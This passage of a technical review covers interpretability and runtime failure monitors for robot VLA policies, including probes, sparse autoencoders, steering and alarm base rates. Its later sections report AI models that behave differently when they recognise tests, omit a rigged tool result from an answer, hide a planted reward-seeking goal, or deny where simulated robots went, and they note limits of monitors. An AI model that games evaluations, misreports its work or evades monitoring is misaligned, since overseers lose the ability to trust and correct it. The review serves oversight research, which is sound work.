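| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12 of 150 | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 86 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

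The edit restored the goal in four of the five models. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, processes images, words and movements in one network and has no separate VLM pathway.

The replay objection is weaker here. The edits change early or middle layers at the positions of the instruction, so the rest of the network still has to use the current image to turn the goal into movements. For $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA, though, the edits in the table write back the average activations from the true instruction, which is close to giving the policy its instruction again. But a smaller edit to $\pi_{0.5}$, which added a single direction at an early layer of the VLM, produced 113 successes in 150 attempts. Information about the goal is therefore compact enough in this model that a monitor might be able to read it before the arm moves.

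These activations meet only part of the definition of a goal representation. The edits supplied a goal when there was none, and the team didn't test whether they could override a competing instruction. When the edit used a direction taken from another task, the arm did the chosen task in only 2 of 150 attempts, but that count doesn't show whether it did the other task instead.

### Which words affect the movement

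*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) looks at individual words. Wulff and Cangelosi changed instructions for $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. They then patched activations from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the altered one, layer by layer in the action expert, and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement.

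Directional words such as "left" and "right" had especially strong effects, as did deleting the instruction. Replacing an object's name with the name of something that wasn't in the scene had little effect, which is consistent with the case of the robot that picked up soup when told to fetch salad dressing. In GR00T, this replacement had about as much effect as substituting a synonym.

The study used recorded frames and compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it can show that changing "left" to "right" altered the predicted movement, but not that the arm would have gone right. It also doesn't contradict Grant and colleagues' finding that policies sometimes succeed without an instruction, because a word can change a movement slightly without changing whether the robot completes the task.

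Wulff and Cangelosi also tested a popular shortcut for this kind of experiment. Patching every layer separately requires many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}})^\top\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $a$ is an activation and $M$ is the error in the movement. This assumes that $M$ changes in a straight line. Suppose $M = a^2$, the altered activation is 0 and the clean one is 1. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, while the true effect is 1.

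The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects in GR00T but only 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$. For directional words in $\pi_{0.5}$, the estimates had the wrong sign in several layers. An overseer who relied on these estimates could dismiss layers that strongly affect where the arm goes.

### Are most features memories of training episodes?

Several teams have also trained SAEs on robot policies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that the large majority of their SAE features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. A minority represented general movements or properties of objects, and steering with these had the expected effects in different tasks and scenes. Policies trained on large, varied datasets had more general features, and fine-tuning on small datasets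 increased memorisation.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out a weakness in this evidence. In their main experiments, Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all image, text and robot-state tokens into one vector before training the SAE.

Averaging activations across image patches could make features look more like memories of episodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains that in language models, averaging over tokens preserves broad properties such as the topic and smooths away details of single tokens. In a robot's camera frame, the table and the lighting affect nearly every patch, while the contact between gripper and bowl affects only a few. Suppose a "this laboratory's table" direction has strength 1 in all 256 patches, and a "gripper touches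 bowl" direction has strength 5 in four of them. After averaging, the table still has strength 1, but the contact falls to 5 × 4/256, or about 0.08. An SAE trained on such averages would probably learn features that identify the laboratory.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because the later study's main experiments don't repeat the memorisation test on SAEs trained without averaging. If Swann and colleagues averaged in the same way for every policy, averaging also can't easily explain why policies trained on varied data had more general features. Some of the memorisation is probably real, but the proportion of memorised features may depend on the method.

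### An accurate reconstruction that breaks the robot

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), some on individual tokens and some on averages across tokens. Many of the averages covered the 50 positions that encode upcoming movements. They then replaced the policy's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot continue.

| Model | Success without SAE | Individual tokens | Averaged tokens |
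|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE explained more than 95% of the variance. If three positions encode hand heights of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, an SAE can reconstruct their average of 2 perfectly, but writing 2 back into all three positions removes the upward movement. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the differences between positions distinguish between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task.

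Whether SAEs worked better when trained on individual tokens or on averages depended on the model. X-VLA did much better with averages, but only for its movements. In its language pathway, the SAE trained on individual tokens successfully restored a goal in 54 of 90 attempts, while the one trained on averages did so in 2.

Success also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the network. In smaller tests, the team added the SAE's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them, and success with averaged tokens rose from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% for X-VLA. This test is easier because it keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. The team has no such result for $\pi_{0.5}$.

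The original OpenVLA was even more fragile. Inserting an SAE at any layer except the last reduced its success rate to zero, even without averaging. Since OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 bins, a small error can make it choose the wrong bin, which then affects the tokens that follow.

Single features are also less informative than their labels suggest. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing one feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. As with the aircraft classifier, the policy may encode the same property in several features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* selects features by their link to key moments in a rollout. Of the rankings it compared, this one produced the strongest effects on OpenVLA, but aggressive edits still exposed limits to safety and interpretability.

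### Features with more than one dimension

A robot's hand position takes three numbers to describe, but an SAE feature has only one. An SAE may therefore need many features, each covering a small region of space, and an overseer would have to work out that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* groups directions into blocks instead:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, usually three, and $D_g$ contains one direction for each number, whereas an ordinary SAE has a single number and a single direction. A block switches on or off as a whole. The magnitude of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual numbers show which version it is, such as how far the gripper is open. The researchers trained these blocks, and ordinary SAEs for comparison, on about 52 million activations of individual tokens.

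To compare blocks with ordinary SAE features, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and used each method to redirect it to another. Each method had 60 trials, with the objects and the basket in new positions each time. With blocks, the robot chose the new object in every trial and completed the task in 93.3%. With SAE features, it chose the new object in 88.3% of trials and completed the task in 75.0%. However, when the researchers edited image tokens, SAE features transferred better to new scenes.

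These results also count against the idea that robot policies in general only replay paths. The edit changed the robot's target, but the robot still had to find it because the objects moved between trials.

The researchers also traced a behaviour to its training data. They found a block in $\pi_{0.5}$ that was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp, and used it to find similar moments in the training recordings. They then trained a new policy that did not learn from the movements at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the data. When someone forced the gripper shut before a grasp, the new policy took much longer to reopen it. The paper's table gives an average of 12.93 seconds instead of 3.13, while its text gives 14.25 instead of 1.89. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary tasks. A developer could use the same approach to find the recordings that taught a robot a dangerous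 habit.

### Steering a robot away from the fork

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, showed early on that changing a model's activations can control a robot. They compared what a VLA's neurons add to its activations with the vectors for words in its vocabulary, and found directions related to how fast and which way the robot moves. Activating these directions changed the behaviour of $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA, in simulation and on a real robot arm.

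Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a linear probe instead. The probe predicts a property $\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$ from the average activation $x$. If the prediction is above a chosen maximum, the controller adds the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

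Suppose $W$ is (3, 4), the probe predicts that the arm will lift an object 0.30 metres, and the limit is 0.10 metres. The change is −0.20 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.024, −0.032), which lowers the prediction by 0.20 metres. If the prediction is within the limits, the controller does nothing.

This method also averages over tokens, but it doesn't cause the collapse that Grant and colleagues found. The controller adds the same small vector to every token, so the differences between tokens remain.

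The table shows how often $\pi_{0.5}$ behaved as the researchers wanted. The wine bottle was simulated, and the other tests used a real robot.

| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Prompt | Häon's method | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
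| Choose a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller did best in every test and added about 1% to computing time, but the robot still put a finger in the coffee in a quarter of the mug trials. The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction stays within the limit, so the robot can still exceed it. Each hardware test had 50 runs, and the researchers fitted the probes to runs of the same tasks. The results therefore don't show whether a probe trained on a banana and a fork would also stop the robot from putting a spoon in the blender.

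Directly restricting the motor commands also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifts an object. An overseer should prefer such a restriction where one exists, because it doesn't depend on a probe being right. Steering is more useful when the task depends on telling objects apart, such as a banana from a fork, because no simple limit on motor commands can do that.

### Tools made for language models

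Many of these difficulties arise because researchers developed their methods on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven cautions about properties that language models have and VLAs often lack. It sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, each of which lacks between two and six of these properties. When a property is missing, the tools still produce plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing.

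One such property is a single stream of activations running through the model. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the VLM and the action expert have separate streams, so a researcher who finds no trace of the goal in one may have missed it in the other. A language model also has a final output step that can show which word its earlier layers make most likely, as in the wolf experiment. An action expert has no equivalent step because it outputs movements instead of words.

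Another caution is that a robot policy's layers may not all be alike, as they are in a typical language model. In GR00T N1.7, only some layers of the action expert take in information from the VLM, and the effects of language rise and fall with this pattern. A language model also produces each word in one pass, while $\pi_{0.5}$ needs ten rounds, starting from noise, to produce each chunk of actions. When Grant and colleagues first injected activations on the real arm without matching the starting noise, the override was weak and the gripper commands were wrong.

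Finally, a robot's movements are harder to check than a language model's next word, which researchers can compare with a known answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. A robot can reach for a bowl along many good paths, so a movement that differs from the demonstration may still be fine. To find out, researchers usually have to let the robot finish the task, so experiments take a lot of computing. Grant and colleagues' study used about 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

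## Monitors that read an agent's activations while it runs

A runtime monitor follows one rollout as it happens and raises an alarm if the robot seems to be going wrong. An operator who may have to stop the robot needs that alarm within a second or two. Many VLAs write no chain of thought, so the monitor has to use the camera images, the robot's movements or the policy's activations. The policy computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds little work, and they may reveal a mistake before the arm's movements do.

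### Naming features by rule

Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor called MIND, which is meant to identify what went wrong as well as when. They first record rollouts and train an SAE on one layer of the policy. For OpenVLA, they use layer 20 and an SAE with 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. The SAE processes each token separately. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the earlier finding that most robot features are memories of training episodes to averaging over tokens. Processing tokens separately also preserves where a feature is active. At an image patch, it represents part of the scene, and at an action position, it represents the coming movement.

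The researchers fix a list of concepts before they look at any feature. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper about to close". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true. If a feature fires on the set $F$ and a concept is true on the set $C$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}$$

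A concept qualifies as a feature's name if the feature detects it with precision of at least 0.9 and recall of at least 0.05, and has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The name then has to pass the same thresholds on held-out rollouts, which for OpenVLA include a task the SAE wasn't trained on.

Suppose a feature named "gripper near the bowl" fires in 200 frames, and the gripper is near the bowl in 190 of them, which gives a precision of 0.95. If the gripper is near the bowl in 1,000 frames altogether, the feature's recall is 0.19. The overseer can trust the feature when it fires but learns little when it doesn't, because it also fails to fire in 810 of the 1,000 frames where the gripper is near the bowl.

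This is a much stricter test than looking at the strongest examples. In OpenVLA, MIND named no neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the policy. But it can only use names from the list, so it can't name anything that nobody thought to label. Linear probes also cover more of the labeled concepts. On a real robot arm running $\pi_{0.5}$, they could decode every concept on the list, while MIND named SAE features of the VLM backbone for 14 concepts in one task and six in the other.

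### Checking that the policy uses them

For decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues also clamped the named feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the simulated robot continue. For 12 of the 14 movement concepts they report for OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random activation directions of the same size never raised that share by more than eight percentage points.

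In $\pi_{0.5}$ the same test moved the arm along the right axis in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. For a small push of size $k$ along a feature's direction $u$, the change in the movement is roughly

$$\Delta a \approx k\, g^\top u$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the movement with respect to the activation. For all nine named features that the team checked, $u$ pointed slightly against $g$. Supervised probes for the same decisions did too, so the SAE is not to blame. A direction can predict a decision very well and still push the other way. An operator who clamped "moving right" to keep the arm away from someone on its left would send it towards that person.

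All 14 OpenVLA concepts are hand movements. They don't include the decision to close the gripper, or states such as "gripper near the bowl", so the only evidence about those features is that they can be decoded.

### From features to an explained alarm

For each named feature, MIND keeps five numbers: whether the feature is active now, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was active for, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model combines these into a score, $s = w^\top z + w_0$, where $z$ lists all the numbers and $w$ their weights. The model learns from frames of successful rollouts and from frames of failed rollouts after things went wrong. An alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the successful training rollouts would trigger an alarm.

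Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages over successful frames. The table shows invented numbers for the gripper that closes short of the bowl.

| Share of recent frames with this feature active | Weight | Usual value | Value now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
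| Gripper about to close | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +1.2 |
| Gripper near the bowl | −2 | 0.6 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The policy was preparing to close the gripper but did not represent the bowl as within reach, so MIND reports that the policy decided to close too early. If "gripper near the bowl" had been active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, a misjudged position would be the better explanation. A small language model summarizes the record in a sentence or two for the operator.

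This diagnosis depends on a feature being inactive, but the naming rule allows features that are inactive most of the time. MIND can pool several features for one concept, which helps, but the results suggest that the problem remains. The notes named the right kind of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. In one task on the real arm, the notes were right for three of the eight failures that could be scored. Some features for holding a lid had fired in that task even though the hand never grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing concepts for some phases of the task. In one real alarm on the bowl task, the decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence, but 32% came from features that are active in every ordinary frame and had stopped firing, which tells an operator very little.

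### How well MIND detects failures

The relevant baseline for the SAE is a monitor of the same kind that reads the full activations but has no named features. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Test | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 |
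| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (simulated) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (simulated) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Using named features therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing. For simulated $\pi_{0.5}$, it also cut false alarms from 6% to 3% of successful rollouts, though with only 88 such rollouts, that is a drop from about five false alarms to three. The median warning came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. The 0.991 comes from a decision-tree version of the monitor, whose score, unlike the linear version's, can't be split exactly into contributions from named features.

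The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because the monitors received only the first six or eight recorded frames of each rollout. Failed rollouts in that simulator run to the time limit, so a monitor given full rollouts could identify failures by length alone. Most failures with the pot happened after both arms had grasped it, which was later than the frames the monitor received.

The real arm failed only 11 times with the pot and lid and 14 times with the cups, and succeeded eight times at each. The confidence intervals for the scores in the table include the score expected from guessing. To check whether more attempts would have helped, Ahmed and colleagues cut the OpenVLA data down to the same counts, and the median score was still at least 0.86. They think the recordings were instead too short, because the operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds. The best of several variants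 that they had fixed in advance reached 0.84 with the pot and lid. It caught eight of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator did, with one false alarm. These results probably overstate how well it works, because it was the best of several variants tested on so few rollouts.

### Training on whole rollouts

MIND needs a label for every frame and an estimate of when each failure began. SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues published in 2025, needs only a success or failure label for each rollout. It trains a small classifier on the policy's activations and gives every frame the label of its rollout. If the robot picks up a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the frames of the grasp as failures too.

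Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same labels but compare only the worst moments. If $s_t$ is the monitor's score at time $t$, their main loss for a failed and a successful rollout is

$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1 and peak scores of 0.9 for the failed rollout and 0.3 for the successful one, the loss is 0.4. Training raises the failed rollout's peak and lowers the successful one's, and this term does not push the scores of the good grasp's frames up or down. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

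The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, for tasks the monitors had not trained on. SAFE-MLP is the stronger of two versions of SAFE in these tests.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated | 64.1% | 71.3% |
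| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm, kitchen | 87.8% | 97.2% |

Park and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. They run the monitor on extra successful rollouts and choose a threshold so that the probability of a false alarm on a new successful rollout should be no higher than a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it could fail if the robot moves to a different kitchen. The accuracies are averages over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful rollouts, which are high rates for a robot that works all day.

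### Monitors trained only on successes

Failed rollouts are expensive to collect, because somebody has to let the robot fail. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, avoid them by training a linear probe on successful demonstrations to predict how much of the task remains. A demonstration of length $T$ provides its own labels, $1 - t/T$, which fall from 1 to 0. At runtime the monitor compares the probe's reading $\hat{\zeta}$ with what is normal at that time:

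$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}(o_t) - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If that is 100 steps, then at step 60 a normal rollout has 0.4 of the task left. If the probe reads 0.7, the score is 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule.

The score depends on elapsed time as well as on the activations. With a useless probe that always read 0.5, the score would be $t/\mu - 0.5$, which is just a timer. A timer still detects many failures because stuck robots take longer. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare their monitor with a timer. Ahmed and colleagues did, and the timer raised the alarm a median of 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND.

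Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their probe on 300 successful and 300 failed simulated rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$. They compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter VLM that estimates progress from video.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | AUROC | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 19% | 64% | 0.03 ms |
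| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Yes | 0.779 | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

The figures in the two "caught" columns are for a false-alarm rate of 5% on successful runs. The probe does well for such a simple method, but monitors trained on failures catch more of them.

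On a real robot arm, the probe had the highest overall AUROC for individual moments, 0.78. But its average across the six tasks was 0.72, lower than the 0.76 average of FAIL-Detect, which flags unusual activations. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, much worse than guessing, but it scored 0.84 on the same task when trained only on other tasks. Scores like these are unstable because each task had only 20 rollouts.

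The team also trained a progress probe on PaliGemma, the VLM on which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built and which had no robot training. It detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on $\pi_{0.5}$. A separate model that sees the same scene can therefore supply most of the signal without access to the policy, perhaps with help from information about elapsed time.

### Would a second model watching the video do better?

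Park and colleagues compared their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM that watched the video so far and judged every frame. The VLM reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. Each check took the VLM 2.3 seconds, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second. An arm that receives 50 commands a second would carry out more than 100 of them before the VLM answered.

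The speed comparison is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is less fair. One frame judged a failure was enough to flag the whole rollout. If the VLM wrongly flagged 1% of frames, independently of one another, it would flag 63% of successful 100-frame rollouts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Hide-and-Seek had also been trained on failures of the same policy, while the VLM had only a prompt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on failures, it did about as well as SAFE.

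An external monitor may notice a bowl that the policy missed, and these tests don't measure that advantage. However, one adversarial patch may mislead both the monitor and the policy. An operator could run a fast probe at every step and call the slower model only when the probe raises an alarm.

### How many alarms are real?

AUROC doesn't depend on how often the robot fails, but the operator's experience does. If the robot fails in a share $r$ of its rollouts, the monitor catches a share $d$ of the failures, and it raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of the successes, then

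$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

If a robot tries to clear 1,000 tables and fails at 20, a monitor with the progress probe's rates in simulation (64% of failures caught, 5% false alarms) catches about 13 failures and raises 49 false alarms. Only 21% of its alarms are real. The last column of the table uses the rates that MIND reached on simulated $\pi_{0.5}$, which are 99% of failures caught and 3% false alarms. The failure rates are made up for illustration.

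| Failure rate | Real alarms if $d$ = 64%, $f$ = 5% | Real alarms if $d$ = 99%, $f$ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the progress-probe test) | 93% | 97% |
| 10% | 59% | 79% |
| 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Forty-nine false alarms hardly matter if the arm pauses for a second each time to check with a slower model, but a person who has to walk over for every alarm will soon stop responding to them.

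If 2% of rollouts fail, the first monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% for 90% of its alarms to be real. Showing that a monitor's rate is that low takes around 2,000 successful rollouts without a false alarm. In MIND's test with the cups, the named features raised no false alarms in eight successful rollouts, but that is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 31%.

### Failing at a task and pursuing the wrong one

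These monitors learn to detect incompetence, because their training labels record whether the robot finished its task, and the failures are mostly missed grasps, dropped objects and stuck arms. They may miss a robot that skilfully does the wrong thing. When a policy told to put a spoon on a towel reaches for a Coke can instead, its activations may resemble those of a successful can-fetching rollout, and a progress probe could report steady progress. If a robot brings a knife to a toddler because somebody asked for the knife, the training label would be "success".

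The same methods could in principle detect a wrong goal or a misreport, given labelled examples. Labelling a wrong goal requires knowing what the policy was pursuing. The camera-swap experiments come closest to providing this knowledge, because the researchers built the shortcut and could tell from the first frame whether a policy favoured it. But such training examples cover only the wrong goals that somebody thought to stage. Labelling a misreport requires knowing what the model registered, which is unclear even for the simulated robots that denied entering a private office.

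If only one rollout in 1,000 involved a wrong goal, at least 97% of the alarms would be false (last row of the table). I would therefore use such a monitor to choose recordings for closer inspection, not to stop the robot.

### What the frontier laboratories are doing

The large AI laboratories have more experience with language models that pursue wrong goals or make false reports. White-box monitoring is their term for using a monitor that reads activations instead of text.

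Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then made them a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team had measured progress by how well sparse codes reconstruct activations, which turned out to be a poor indicator of usefulness. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but the classifiers mostly didn't. They still recommend SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, but for a known target they advise collecting labelled data and trying the simplest method first.

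Their main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. MIND's results fit this advice, because its named features detect failures about as well as the full activations. The reason to use them in a robot would be the explanations they provide, which so far are often wrong.

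Anthropic has developed a different way to get explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. Another, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the activation from the description alone, and training minimises

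$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of text, and by penalising the verbaliser when its output differs too much from ordinary language.

The researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, in a case much like a robot's misreports. The model had to solve a sum with a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

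The method also helped find a planted goal. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a scoring model would reward, and to hide this. AI agents that audited it with the text descriptions could identify this goal without seeing the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help them do so.

The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other methods. Generating descriptions is also far too slow for a runtime monitor. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so the 256 image patches in one OpenVLA frame would need about 128,000. The method can't be applied directly to an action expert, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes and an action expert doesn't produce text.

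Anthropic's interpretability team is now moving further in this direction. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. VLAs that output only movements already write out no reasoning at all.

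The DeepMind and Anthropic experiments described here used language models that read text, with no camera images or robots. The incidents that Lindsey cites as motivation include cyber exploits and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In a robot, the text descriptions would be easiest to try on a planning VLM, because it writes text. The simulated robots that denied entering the office would make a good first case, since the simulator records where they went and the descriptions might help distinguish what the robots knew from what they only suspected.
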